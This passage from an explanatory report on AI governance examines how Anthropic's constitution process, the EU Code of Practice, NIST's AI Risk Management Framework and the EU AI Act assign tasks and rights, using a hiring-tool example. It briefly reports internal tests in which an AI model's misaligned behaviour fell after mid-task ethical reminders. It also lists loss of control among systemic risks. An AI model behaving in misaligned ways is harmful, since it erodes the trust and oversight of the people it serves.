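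Anthropic also replaced Claude's constitution in January 2026. Its staff led the writing of the new version, *Claude's Constitution* by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), which also credits several Claude models. Willison (2026) counted fifteen named outside reviewers, two of them Catholic clergy. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, asked whether outsiders would ever have meaningful authority to amend the text.

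Anthropic has since held talks with scholars, clergy and others from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. In *Widening the conversation on frontier AI*, the company hopes that these talks "might inform" Claude's constitution, but this wording doesn't commit it to any change. One conversation led to an experiment. Scholars of neuroscience and character had discussed how a mentor can act as an outside conscience, so Anthropic gave Claude a tool that returned a reminder of its ethical commitments in the middle of a task. Misaligned behaviour fell markedly in several internal tests, though the company had not yet established how much of this came from the reminder and how much from the pause. The experiment is a good example of people outside AI contributing useful knowledge, but it is weaker evidence for giving affected people a say, since Anthropic had invited the scholars for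 their expertise.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary set of rules for the whole industry that helps developers comply with the AI Act. Thirteen independent experts appointed by the European Commission wrote it between September 2024 and July 2025, publishing three drafts before the final version.

Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening online meeting on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, according to the European Commission. They included model developers, companies that build on the models, campaign groups, academics and independent experts. All had to qualify and sign up in advance. Individuals such as job applicants could take part only through an organisation that represented them. After the first draft, participants commented in working groups, answered the experts' questions in polls and sent in 354 written responses,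 the Commission reported. They had until 30 March 2025 to comment on the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

Not everyone had the same access to the drafting. The Commission acknowledged that the first draft drew on a general consultation and a separate workshop for model developers. Euronews (2025) reported an investigation by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which found that 15 US companies had attended such workshops with the experts in charge, while campaign groups, publishers and small businesses had limited access. For the last round, the Commission again offered developers their own workshops, and the experts planned to invite civil society organisations too. There is a reasonable case for separate meetings with developers because they know best what the rules would require of them, but they also have the most to gain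 from weak rules.

*Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the two groups also planned a complaint to the European Ombudsman in June 2025, alleging that consultancies hired to support the drafting had conflicts of interest. Both groups campaign against corporate lobbying, so their judgement that companies weakened the code calls for more caution than their count of who attended.

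One change to the drafts bears directly on the hiring example. The first draft named large-scale discrimination as a type of systemic risk, alongside dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control, but by the third it was on a secondary list of risks for developers to consider. Under the final code, developers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but the code no longer requires every developer to assess discrimination specifically.

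It is hard to tell whose comments led to this. Companies wanted a shorter list, but some experts also thought that discrimination arises mainly from how deployers use a model, and that other parts of the AI Act deal with it better. Copyright holders seem to have done better than job applicants. Developers that follow the final code promise not to bypass paywalls or crawl known piracy sites, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. This is weak evidence of influence, because the AI Act itself requires developers to have a copyright policy.

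Industry groups complained that the code was too strict, while civil society groups complained that the thirteen experts who drafted it had deferred to technology companies. Google had told the Commission in January 2025 that other participants "heavily outweighed" model developers, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. Other participants did outnumber developers, but no participant had a vote on the text. The experts could accept or ignore any comment, so the chance to explain a case to them in a small meeting mattered more than numbers.

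## How the NIST AI Risk Management Framework assigns tasks

The EU's code gives tasks only to developers of general-purpose models. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) covers organisations along the value chain, so the model company, the software firm and the employer in the hiring example could each use it. Congress called for the framework in a 2020 law, and NIST released it in January 2023 after three workshops and public comments on two drafts. Its use is voluntary, and an organisation can apply all or part of it.

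### The four functions

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the work into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Govern covers the policies, training and lines of responsibility that the other three depend on. Under Map, an organisation works out what a system is for, where people will use it and whom it might affect, then makes an initial decision on whether to proceed. Measure covers testing, both before deployment and regularly afterwards. Under Manage, the organisation ranks the risks it has found and decides whether to reduce, transfer, avoid or accept each one.

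In Map, the software firm might record that the tool will score accounts clerks, and that a seasonal worker's résumé can look full of gaps. It would then measure how many points applicants lose for those gaps, and manage the problem by removing dates or by accepting that some qualified people will lose out. If the mapping suggested that scoring was a poor way to choose clerks, the firm could drop the product before building it.

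NIST breaks the functions down into 72 subcategories, each describing a result. Map 1.5, for example, reads "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented," without naming who should determine them. Most of the other subcategories have the same form, and NIST lists the people involved separately.

### Who performs each task

In an appendix to the framework, NIST describes the main kinds of task and gives examples of who performs them. The Carnegie Mellon review of AI tools reused NIST's actor categories.

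| Task | What it involves | Who performs it |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Setting the system's purpose and requirements, collecting data | Data scientists, product managers, funders, lawyers, "members of impacted communities" |
| Development | Building or choosing the model, training and testing it | Machine-learning experts, developers, outside suppliers |
| Deployment | Piloting the system, checking that it is legal and fits existing systems | System integrators, software developers, operators, end users |
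| Operation and monitoring | Running the system, regularly assessing its output and effects | Operators, people who interpret the output, auditors, managers, researchers |
| Testing | Examining the system at every stage, finding and fixing problems | Testers, with different people ideally checking the system against its requirements |
| Impact assessment | Examining effects such as bias, and questions of safety and liability | Assessors with technical, social and legal expertise |
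| Procurement | Buying models, products or services from others | People with financial, legal or policy authority |
| Governance and oversight | Taking responsibility for the organisation that builds or uses the system | Managers, senior leaders, the board |

The framework gives the employer several tasks, although the employer has only a small part in the technology. It performs procurement when it buys the tool, deployment when it leaves the cut-off at 70, and operation when it runs the tool on real applicants. To the employer, the software firm is a "third-party entity", responsible for design and development. NIST warns that such a supplier's risk tolerance may not match its customer's.

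The applicant could take part in design, perhaps by helping decide what the tool should reward. NIST doesn't mention affected people under deployment, monitoring or testing, although those are the stages when somebody chooses the cut-off and looks for wrongful rejections. A separate entry in the appendix defines affected people but gives them no task. NIST assigns oversight to insiders, whom it describes as "concerned with the impact and sustainability of the organization as a whole".

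### Two audiences

The framework's most important division is between two audiences. In NIST's *Audience* (2023), the primary audience consists of the people who carry out or manage the design, development, deployment, evaluation and use of AI systems, and who "drive AI risk management efforts". Affected people, campaign groups, researchers, standards bodies and trade associations belong to a separate audience that "informs the primary audience".

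According to NIST, members of this second audience can help others understand a system's setting and effects, supply norms and guidance, promote discussion of trade-offs, and "designate boundaries for AI operation". But NIST does not require the primary audience to respect those boundaries. If an organisation of disabled people declared that no hiring tool should mark down career gaps, the software firm could carry on as before. A trade association for software firms could also propose boundaries, and would probably have more money to do so.

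The two audiences overlap a little. End users such as the employer's recruiter belong to the second, but NIST also gives them deployment tasks. A job-seeker who joined the software firm's design team would also be doing the primary audience's work.

It makes sense to give most of the work to the people who control the system. The weakness is that they also decide how much risk is acceptable. NIST does not prescribe a risk tolerance, and where no established guideline exists, "organizations should define reasonable risk tolerance". The software firm could therefore decide that wrongly rejecting 2 in every 100 qualified applicants is reasonable. NIST does set one limit, though the organisation judges when it applies. If severe harm is already occurring, or a risk is catastrophic, the organisation should safely halt development and use of the system until it has the risk under control.

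### Outside feedback in the subcategories

Only five of the 72 subcategories mention affected or impacted communities by name, though others call for feedback from outsiders more generally. The main ones leave a good deal to the organisation:

| Subcategory | What NIST calls for | What the organisation decides |
|---|---|---|
| Govern 5.1 | Policies to "collect, consider, prioritize, and integrate feedback" from outside the team | Whose feedback to seek and how much priority to give it |
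| Govern 5.2 | Ways to "regularly incorporate adjudicated feedback" into the system | Who adjudicates |
| Map 5.1 | Estimates of each impact, based on past uses, incident reports, outside feedback "or other data" | Whether to use outside feedback at all |
| Map 5.2 | Staff and practices for "regular engagement with relevant AI actors" | Who is relevant |
| Measure 1.3 | Consulting affected communities and others "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance" | Whether consultation is necessary |
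| Measure 3.3 | Processes for affected communities to "report problems and appeal system outcomes" | Who hears an appeal, how quickly, and what a successful one changes |
| Measure 4.3 | Records of whether performance has improved or declined, based on consultations and field data | Whom to consult and how often |
| Manage 4.1 | Monitoring plans that include user input, "appeal and override" | Who can override the system |
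| Manage 4.3 | Telling affected communities about incidents and errors | When and how to tell them |

Govern 5.1 is weaker than it looks, because the people outside "the team that developed or deployed the AI system" can still work for the same company. Under a literal reading, the software firm could meet it by asking its own sales staff for feedback.

The wording of Measure 1.3 allows a firm's risk tolerance to determine whether it consults the people most likely to object to that tolerance. A firm with a high tolerance for wrongly rejecting applicants could conclude that it needn't consult them, and they would then have no chance to object.

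Measure 3.3 offers affected people the most because it calls for a way to appeal, which is a form of redress. An employer that followed it would let the applicant challenge her score of 64. But she would first have to know that software had scored her, and none of the framework's 72 subcategories specifically calls for telling her.

NIST recognises in the framework's introductory chapter that residual risk falls on affected people as well as users, but Manage 1.4, the subcategory on documenting this risk, covers only the risks to "downstream acquirers of AI systems and end users". In the hiring example, those are the employer and its recruiter. Manage 1.4 therefore leaves out the 200 qualified applicants whom the tool wrongly rejects each year, although the software firm should have considered them under Map 5.1.

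NIST also publishes a Playbook of suggested actions. One is to "capture, act upon and share feedback from end users and potentially impacted communities", which goes somewhat further than the framework's provision for considering feedback. However, the Playbook is also voluntary.

### Profiles for particular technologies and industries

A profile is a version of the framework for one technology or industry. In July 2024, NIST published a profile for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. President Biden's executive order on AI required it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but NIST still offers the profile. It describes 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, including risks from combining parts from several suppliers, and suggests actions for dealing with them. These suggestions don't give anyone a firmer duty than the main framework does.

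*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, adapts the framework to general-purpose models and narrows its main audience to developers of the largest and most advanced models. In version 1.1, of January 2025, the researchers changed most references to general-purpose "systems" to "models", to reflect their greater focus on upstream development. Firms that build products on a model can also use the guidance, and deployers can use it to judge whether the model's developer followed good practice.

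The Berkeley researchers also set minimum steps for anyone using their profile. These high-priority steps are tied to 11 of NIST's 72 subcategories. For example, a developer should set limits on the risk it will tolerate, identify foreseeable misuse, and have testers attack the model to find dangerous capabilities. The minimum steps leave out Measure 3.3, on appeals, as well as Govern 5.1 and Measure 1.3. They cover Map 5.1, but outside feedback is only one possible source of evidence there. The step for Govern 4.2 mentions affected communities as one of several groups to whom a developer might report risks.

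These priorities are reasonable for a model company, which doesn't know of the applicant and could hardly review her rejection. They protect her only if the software firm and the employer take on the rest of NIST's scheme. The researchers acknowledge that their profile doesn't contain all the guidance that particular industries and applications may need.

NIST's planned profile for critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems, is aimed at deployers, the organisations that operate the infrastructure. According to *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), the profile would help operators choose precautions and then communicate their requirements to developers and suppliers. A water company might, for example, require a control system to alert a human supervisor when conditions turn bad and to keep running safely at reduced capacity. If many operators made the same demand, suppliers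 would have more reason to meet it, much as they did for British financial firms.

The households that drink the water are not among the profile's named audiences. Sheh and Stanley invite comments from "the broader community", so a residents' group could respond, but it would be advising the operators and their suppliers.

### The pending revision

NIST is revising version 1.0 of the framework, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page. A note above NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) cites the AI Action Plan of July 2025, in which the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST (2026) included the revision in a list of tasks it presented in March, but it appears not to have published a draft by early December 2026.

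The instruction affects some of the passages about who takes part. The category Govern 3 concerns diversity, equity and inclusion in the workforce that manages risk, and the appendix lists specialists in these areas among a system's designers. The subcategories on consulting affected communities and hearing their appeals don't use those terms, so NIST could follow the instruction without changing those subcategories, though a broader rewrite could weaken or strengthen them.

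In May 2026 NIST held a workshop on AI incidents for more than 400 people from government, industry, universities and elsewhere. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), NIST's November announcement of the resulting report, lists clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users as future work. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", a term that NIST is adopting under an executive order of 29 September.) So nearly four years after the framework came out, NIST still regards the division of work as unclear, at least for incidents. That list of groups again leaves out people who are affected by a system without using it.

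### What a voluntary framework can assign

The framework is voluntary. NIST says that risk management needs suitable incentives and accountability within an organisation, and that using the framework alone "will not lead to these changes or provide the appropriate incentives". Organisations can also choose which subcategories to apply, so an employer could apply 71 of them, leave out the one on appeals, and still truthfully say that it used the framework.

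But others can make parts of the framework binding. The employer's contract with the software firm could require the firm to set up the appeals process in Measure 3.3. The firm would then owe that duty to the employer, and the applicant probably couldn't enforce it herself.

Legislators can also reward companies for following NIST's guidance. Under the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, passed in 2025, a company has a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. Courts and regulators might use such documents as a standard of care even without a law like this. In *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, the law firm Crowell & Moring thinks a related NIST draft on cybersecurity could become a de facto benchmark for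 regulators and plaintiffs.

The OCC, which regulates US national banks, has given its examiners a framework for evaluating how banks use AI, including in credit decisions (OCC, 2026). Like NIST's framework, it covers testing, suppliers and internal audit. But a bank has to answer to an examiner, whereas an employer using NIST's framework can assess its own work. The EU AI Act goes further by making many such tasks legal duties.

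It is harder to tell whether organisations that adopt NIST's framework behave differently. When NIST released it, the agency left evaluation of the framework's effectiveness to future work and encouraged users to assess their own progress. NIST also points readers to examples of organisations using the framework. These can show that a company wrote new policies, but a company that volunteers for extra risk management may already have been unusually careful. A better test would compare how many wrongful rejections similar employers found and reversed before and after some of them adopted the framework.

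Few of the 130 AI practitioners surveyed had involved people like the applicant, although published guidance widely recommends it. The survey did not test NIST's framework, but it gives little reason to expect that advice alone will lead practitioners to involve her.

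## How the EU AI Act assigns duties and rights

The EU's AI Act turns many of the tasks that NIST recommends into legal duties and specifies who must perform each one. The Act became law in 2024 but applies in stages, and a July 2026 amendment postponed its rules on hiring tools until December 2027. The software firm and the employer in the hiring example therefore don't yet have most of the duties below.

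Suppose the employer is in the EU. In the Act's terms, the model company is the provider of a general-purpose AI model, the software firm is the provider of an AI system, and the employer is that system's deployer. The Act also applies to "affected persons" in the EU, such as the applicant, but its list of definitions doesn't include that term. The European Parliament proposed a definition in 2023, but negotiators dropped it.

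The extent of a provider's or deployer's duties depends mainly on what the system is for. The Act bans nine practices, including emotion recognition at work, and places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists résumé-sorting software as an example. A provider can avoid the high-risk label if its system performs only a minor task, such as organizing files, but not if the system profiles people, as a tool that scores applicants does.

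### Providers of high-risk systems

Most of the duties for the hiring tool fall on the software firm. Under Article 9, it has to manage risk for as long as the tool is in use. It must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them both for normal use and for foreseeable misuse, and reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable. Its other main duties are:

- **Data (Article 10):** examine the training data for bias.
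- **Documentation (Articles 11 and 18):** describe how the tool works and how the firm tested it, and keep the file for ten years.
- **Instructions for use (Article 13):** tell the employer how accurate the tool is, which circumstances create risks and, where appropriate, how it performs on particular groups.
- **Human oversight (Article 14):** design the tool so that a person can understand its output and override it.
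- **Monitoring after sale (Article 72):** collect and review data on how the tool performs in use.
- **Incident reports (Article 73):** report serious incidents to the national regulator, usually within 15 days, or within 10 if someone may have died as a result.

Under the Act, serious incidents include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act marked up by lawyers at Osborne Clarke. California's SB 53, by contrast, focuses on catastrophes. If the tool marked down career gaps and so unlawfully disadvantaged women, the firm would have to report it under the EU Act even though nobody was injured. But most of the 200 wrongful rejections a year would probably not count as incidents, because rejecting a good candidate by mistake is not in itself illegal.

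Under the Act, the software firm judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. For hiring tools, the firm also carries out its own conformity assessment, the check before sale that a system meets the Act's requirements. It could therefore decide that wrongly rejecting 2 in every 100 qualified applicants is acceptable and certify the tool itself, much as it could under NIST's framework. But under the Act, a regulator can demand the firm's documentation, disagree with its judgement, and order changes or fine it.

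Importers and distributors have smaller duties. If the software firm were American, a German company that brought the tool onto the EU market under the American firm's name would be the importer. It would have to check that the firm had done the conformity assessment and supplied the documents. A distributor must check that the tool comes with instructions and has its CE marking, the sign that the provider declares it compliant. Both must hold back a tool if they have reason to think it breaks the rules.

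### Deployers

*Article 26*, on the European Commission's website, requires the employer to follow the software firm's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A recruiter who could see the applicant's score of 64 but had no power to change the result would not meet this requirement. But the article doesn't say that a person must read each rejected résumé.

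The employer must also monitor the tool. If it has reason to think that using the tool as instructed could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the software firm and the regulator without undue delay and stop using the tool. If it identifies a serious incident, it must tell the software firm immediately, then any importer or distributor and the regulator. It must keep any of the tool's automatic logs that it controls for at least six months, and ensure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative.

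The duty to stop is the strongest of these because an employer that knows about a danger can no longer choose to accept the risk on the applicants' behalf. The monitoring duty is weaker because the employer monitors "on the basis of the instructions for use". If the instructions don't mention comparing rejections of people with and without career gaps, the employer might comply without finding the pattern.

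Article 26 also requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on those workers. The applicant isn't yet a worker there, but a separate paragraph covers her. It requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system for a listed use, such as hiring, makes or helps to make decisions about them. NIST's framework has no specific equivalent.

In 2023, Parliament wanted employers to consult workers' representatives and try to reach an agreement with them, but the final Act only requires employers to inform them. The Act lets EU countries give workers stronger rights. In Germany, for example, a company needs its works council's consent to guidelines for selecting new employees, including when it uses AI to draw them up. But existing employees elect the works council, and their interests may differ from those of outside applicants.

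### How a deployer becomes a provider

Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

Suppose the employer cancels its subscription to the hiring tool, and a recruiter instead scores résumés with a general-purpose AI assistant that staff already use. The assistant's developer doesn't intend it for hiring. The employer has given it that purpose, so the assistant becomes a high-risk system and the employer becomes its provider. The employer would then have to manage the system's risks, prepare technical documentation and complete a conformity assessment, while keeping its duties as a deployer. An employer with 30 staff is unlikely to be able to do all this and may not realise that it has to.

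The result depends partly on how the provider marketed the assistant, because a system's intended purpose includes the uses its provider describes in sales materials. If the advertisements showed recruiters using the assistant to rank candidates, the provider could hardly claim that only the employer intended it for hiring.

The employer can make smaller changes to the original hiring tool without becoming its provider. It would remain a deployer if it lowered the cut-off from 70 to 60, provided the software firm had planned for customers to adjust the cut-off. Retraining the tool on the employer's past hires would probably be a substantial modification, unless the software firm had allowed for this in its conformity assessment.

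Once the employer is the provider, the assistant's maker is no longer the provider of that system but must still help the employer, unless the maker clearly specified that nobody should turn the assistant into a high-risk system. Under the July amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), this help includes, where relevant, access for testing and enough technical documentation to check compliance, as well as a warning about known failures. The amendment also made refusing to help punishable by a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover.

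### How information passes along the chain

With the original hiring tool, the main duties to share information are as follows:

| From | To | What | Article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model company | Software firm | The model's capabilities and limitations | 53 |
| Model company and other suppliers | Software firm | Whatever information, access and help the firm needs to comply, set out in a written agreement | 25 |
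| Software firm | Employer | Instructions, accuracy, known risks | 13 |
| Employer | Software firm | Relevant findings from monitoring, serious incidents | 26 |
| Software firm | National regulator | Serious incidents | 73 |
| Employer | Applicant | That it used the tool and, on request, an explanation | 26 and 86 |

The written agreement could matter more than the model company's general documentation. That documentation has to cover topics such as the model's intended tasks, its permitted uses and the kinds of data it was trained on, but the Act doesn't list results from bias tests on résumés among the required contents. The software firm would have to obtain those results through the agreement or run its own tests. The Commission can publish voluntary template contract terms to help with such agreements.

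Suppliers of free, open-source tools don't have to make a written agreement, but suppliers of general-purpose models do, even when the model is open-source. It is unclear how this could work when someone downloads a model without contacting the company that made it.

A software firm that can't get the information it needs can complain to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. According to *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, from the trade publication PPC Land, the firm must identify itself, and the model company can see the file when it defends itself. PPC Land expects this to affect how often firms complain, which seems right because a small firm whose product depends on one model has good reason to avoid a public quarrel with the model's maker. Employees and others with a professional connection to a model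 company can report it anonymously through a separate channel.

### Providers of general-purpose models

Article 53 gives every maker of a general-purpose model four main duties. The maker must document the model for the authorities, give information to firms that build on it, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Makers of free, open-source models are exempt from the first two unless the model poses a systemic risk, which is roughly a large-scale danger that comes from the most advanced capabilities.

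The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Under Article 55, the provider of such a model must evaluate it, including through simulated attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties do not require the provider to check how a particular employer uses a hiring tool.

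The rules mostly do not apply to research and testing before release, except for testing in real-world conditions. This exclusion led to the legal dispute over the Commission's planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic.

Developers can show that they meet these duties by following the Code of Practice, which thirteen experts drafted with comments from companies and others. The Code has three chapters. Under the transparency chapter, a developer fills in a standard form about its model and normally answers requests from downstream firms within 14 days. The copyright chapter covers matters such as paywalls and piracy sites. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Developers that follow it write a safety framework, test their models for the four named dangers and any other systemic risks they identify, and send the AI Office a report on each model. With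 some exceptions, they also have independent evaluators test the models.

The developer still sets its own criteria for how much systemic risk is acceptable, although it has to justify them to the AI Office. This is stricter than earlier voluntary frameworks because a regulator can ask questions and impose fines, but people who might bear the risk have no part in the decision.

Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, but still has to comply with Articles 53 to 55 by other means. Developers that sign can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, but the EU amendment describes codes of practice as having "limited legal effect". Unlike following an official EU standard, following the code does not create a legal presumption that a developer complies with the Act. The amendment also removed the Commission's power to approve the code and give it general validity throughout the EU.

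### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination, before they first use it. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. It does not cover systems for critical infrastructure. A town council that used the hiring tool to choose an accounts clerk would therefore have to do this assessment, while a private employer using it to fill the same job would not.

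The European Commission's *Article 27* lists six things that an assessment must contain. For the council, these would be:

1. how it will use the tool in its hiring process
2. how long and how often it will use the tool
3. the kinds of people the tool is likely to affect, for example parents, seasonal workers and disabled applicants
4. the specific risks of harm to those people, taking account of the software firm's information
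5. how people will oversee the tool
6. what the council will do if the harm happens, including how it will handle complaints

The council must update the assessment if any of this changes. It can also reuse an earlier assessment of a similar case, or one by the software firm. That saves money, but the firm may know nothing about the seasonal workers in the council's region.

The council must send the results of its assessment to the regulator but doesn't need permission to go ahead. Most public authorities must also publish a summary in an EU database. Banks and insurers don't have to, so a person refused a loan might never see the assessment that covered her.

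The Commission's original proposal, in 2021, contained no such assessment. More than 100 civil society organisations called for one later that year, and Parliament added it to its negotiating position in June 2023. The governments of the EU countries had to agree to the final text, which is much weaker:

| | Parliament's version (2023) | Final Act (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must do it | Nearly all deployers of high-risk systems | Public bodies, providers of public services, and some lenders and insurers |
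| Affected people | Larger deployers must involve their representatives as far as possible and give bodies such as equality agencies six weeks to respond | The preamble says that deployers "could" involve them |
| If the deployer has no plan to reduce the harm | It must not use the system | No equivalent rule |
| Environmental harm | Included | Left out |

Of these cuts, the removal of the duty to involve affected people matters most for shared governance. Parliament's version would have counted as consultation on Arnstein's ladder, because the deployer could still have ignored the answers. But organisations representing applicants could have explained seasonal work to the council before it used the tool. Under the final Act, the council can write the whole assessment without speaking to anyone outside its own staff.

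The penalties are weaker too. The Act's list of provisions whose breach carries a set maximum fine includes Article 26 but not Article 27. For deployers under national supervision, the penalty for skipping an Article 27 assessment therefore depends on each country's rules.

### What affected people receive

Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act can complain to the regulator. The applicant wouldn't have to show that she was harmed, and an organisation could complain instead of her. According to the European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*, regulators can inspect a provider's documents, data and source code, so after a complaint they could uncover information that the applicant couldn't find alone.

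The AI Act only requires the regulator to take a complaint into account. Under EU data protection law, a person can go to court if the authority fails to report on the progress or outcome of a complaint within three months. The AI Act gives complainants no similar right. *Recital 170* in its preamble says that EU and national law already provide effective remedies.

The applicant might also struggle to work out where to complain. The AI Office handles complaints about systems that are part of very large online platforms and, with some exceptions, systems whose maker also made the underlying model. The hiring tool falls into neither group, so she would complain to a national regulator. If she had applied through a tool built into LinkedIn, she would complain to the AI Office about the tool but to the national regulator about how the employer used it. The AI Office's complaints form is not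 anonymous.

Her other main right is to an explanation. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, she can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on her, and she must consider them harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The employer might have to tell her that the software gave her 64, that the cut-off was 70 and that nobody read her résumé. It is less clear whether the employer must also explain why she scored 64, which it might not know.

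BEUC, the European federation of consumer organisations, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. Austria's Sozialministerium similarly observes in *Enlightenment 4.0*, a manual for businesses, that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court. An explanation that mentioned only "automated processing of your application" would be of little use for either purpose.

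Affected people can also have indirect influence through the Advisory Forum, which advises the Commission and the EU countries' representatives on the Act. On 1 June 2026, the Commission announced the forum's 174 members, chosen from more than 700 applications, according to its page *AI Advisory Forum*. Five permanent members, including the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency and three standards bodies, also take part. *The Advisory Forum* (2026), from the reference site artificialintelligenceact.eu, says the membership must balance commercial and non-commercial interests and members need recognised expertise in AI.

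None of the forum's seats is reserved for affected people. A trade union or disability organisation could hold one, but not an applicant whose only expertise is her own experience. The forum can give opinions when the Commission or the countries' representatives ask, and the Commission must consult it about requests for technical standards. This consultation could be useful because the standards will affect how software firms test for bias. But the forum can't block a standard or decide individual cases.

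The Act gives the applicant no vote or veto, and no say in how much risk is acceptable. A private employer doesn't have to consult her before buying or using the tool. Under the Act, she can't demand that a person reread her résumé, that the employer reverse its decision or that anyone compensate her, and she has no right to the tool's technical documentation.

Other EU laws fill some of these gaps. If software alone made the decision, as in her case, data protection law generally gives her the right to contest it and have a person review it. Discrimination law can give her compensation if the tool unlawfully discriminated against her. Since July 2026, consumer organisations have also been able to bring collective lawsuits over breaches of the AI Act, but a job applicant probably doesn't count as a consumer.

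### Which rules apply in December 2026

Parliament approved the amendment on 16 June 2026, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The governments of the EU countries agreed on 29 June. The regulation itself is dated 8 July, appeared in the EU's official journal on 24 July and took effect three days later. The timetable is now:

| Date | What starts |
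|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans, and the duty on providers and deployers to support staff's understanding of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models, though models already on the market have until August 2027 |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including complaints, the labelling of AI-generated content, and the Commission's power to enforce the duties for general-purpose models |
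| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, education and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices |

The applicant can already complain to a regulator, but not about the employer's duties under Article 26, which don't apply yet. For now, her complaint would have to concern something else, such as the use of software to try to read her emotions in a video interview, which the Act already bans.

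It is also unclear whether she can demand an explanation yet. The *Article 86* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date, and the amendment didn't change that article. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so an employer could reasonably argue that it doesn't have to give an explanation before then.

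The Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, will apply to a system lawfully put on the market before December 2027 only once its design changes significantly. The amendment's preamble says that a single unit is enough to qualify for this exemption, so a software firm could sell one copy in November 2027 and keep selling the same version for years. The exemption also covers deployers, so an employer might not have to tell applicants about the tool. The exemption ends in August 2030 for systems for public authorities.

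The exemption may not last long for tools built on language models, because software firms often replace the underlying model. Whether a new model is a significant change of design will probably be disputed. The rule gives a firm some reason to keep an old model, even if a newer one would be fairer to applicants.

The amendment left Article 26 unchanged but postponed it by 16 months for hiring tools. It did alter several other rules for deployers:

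- They must now "support the development" of their staff's understanding of AI, where previously they had to do their best to ensure a sufficient level of it.
- They may use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. The amendment doesn't require them to look for bias.
- They can refer to a data protection assessment in their fundamental rights assessment, which avoids repeating the same work.
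- The Commission must write guidelines on Article 26, which should reduce the shortage of guidance for deployers.

Equality bodies and similar authorities can still get documents that companies keep under the Act, but an amendment now requires them to go through the regulator. They keep any powers they have under other laws to request information directly. If those powers are weak, the extra step could slow an investigation on an applicant's behalf.

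### Whether the Act demands too much or gives too little

Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar, thinks the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she calls the amendment's changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that they mainly bought time. This is largely true of the high-risk duties, most of which will still apply after the delay. According to the amendment, the burden has been heavier than expected, mainly because technical standards and national authorities arrived late. More time could solve that problem without any change to the duties.

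The Commission's 2021 impact assessment estimated that a provider would spend €6,000 to €7,000 on compliance for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 on verification. Human oversight would cost each deployer €5,000 to €8,000 a year. If a hiring tool had 2,000 customers, they would together spend €10 million to €16 million a year on oversight, far more than the software firm would spend on its own compliance. These rough estimates predate widespread use of large language models and may be far off, but they suggest that small deployers have at least as much reason to complain as software firms do.

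Many deployers may not know they have these duties. In IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, a practitioner who helps companies prepare for the Act reports often hearing that compliance is "the vendor's job". One adviser's clients are not a representative sample, but the belief is understandable because so much guidance is written for developers.

Critics who think the Act gives affected people too little can point out that negotiators weakened or removed many of those people's rights. Their strongest complaint is that although a private employer has to tell the applicant about the tool, she can demand an explanation only after being rejected, when someone else may already have the job.

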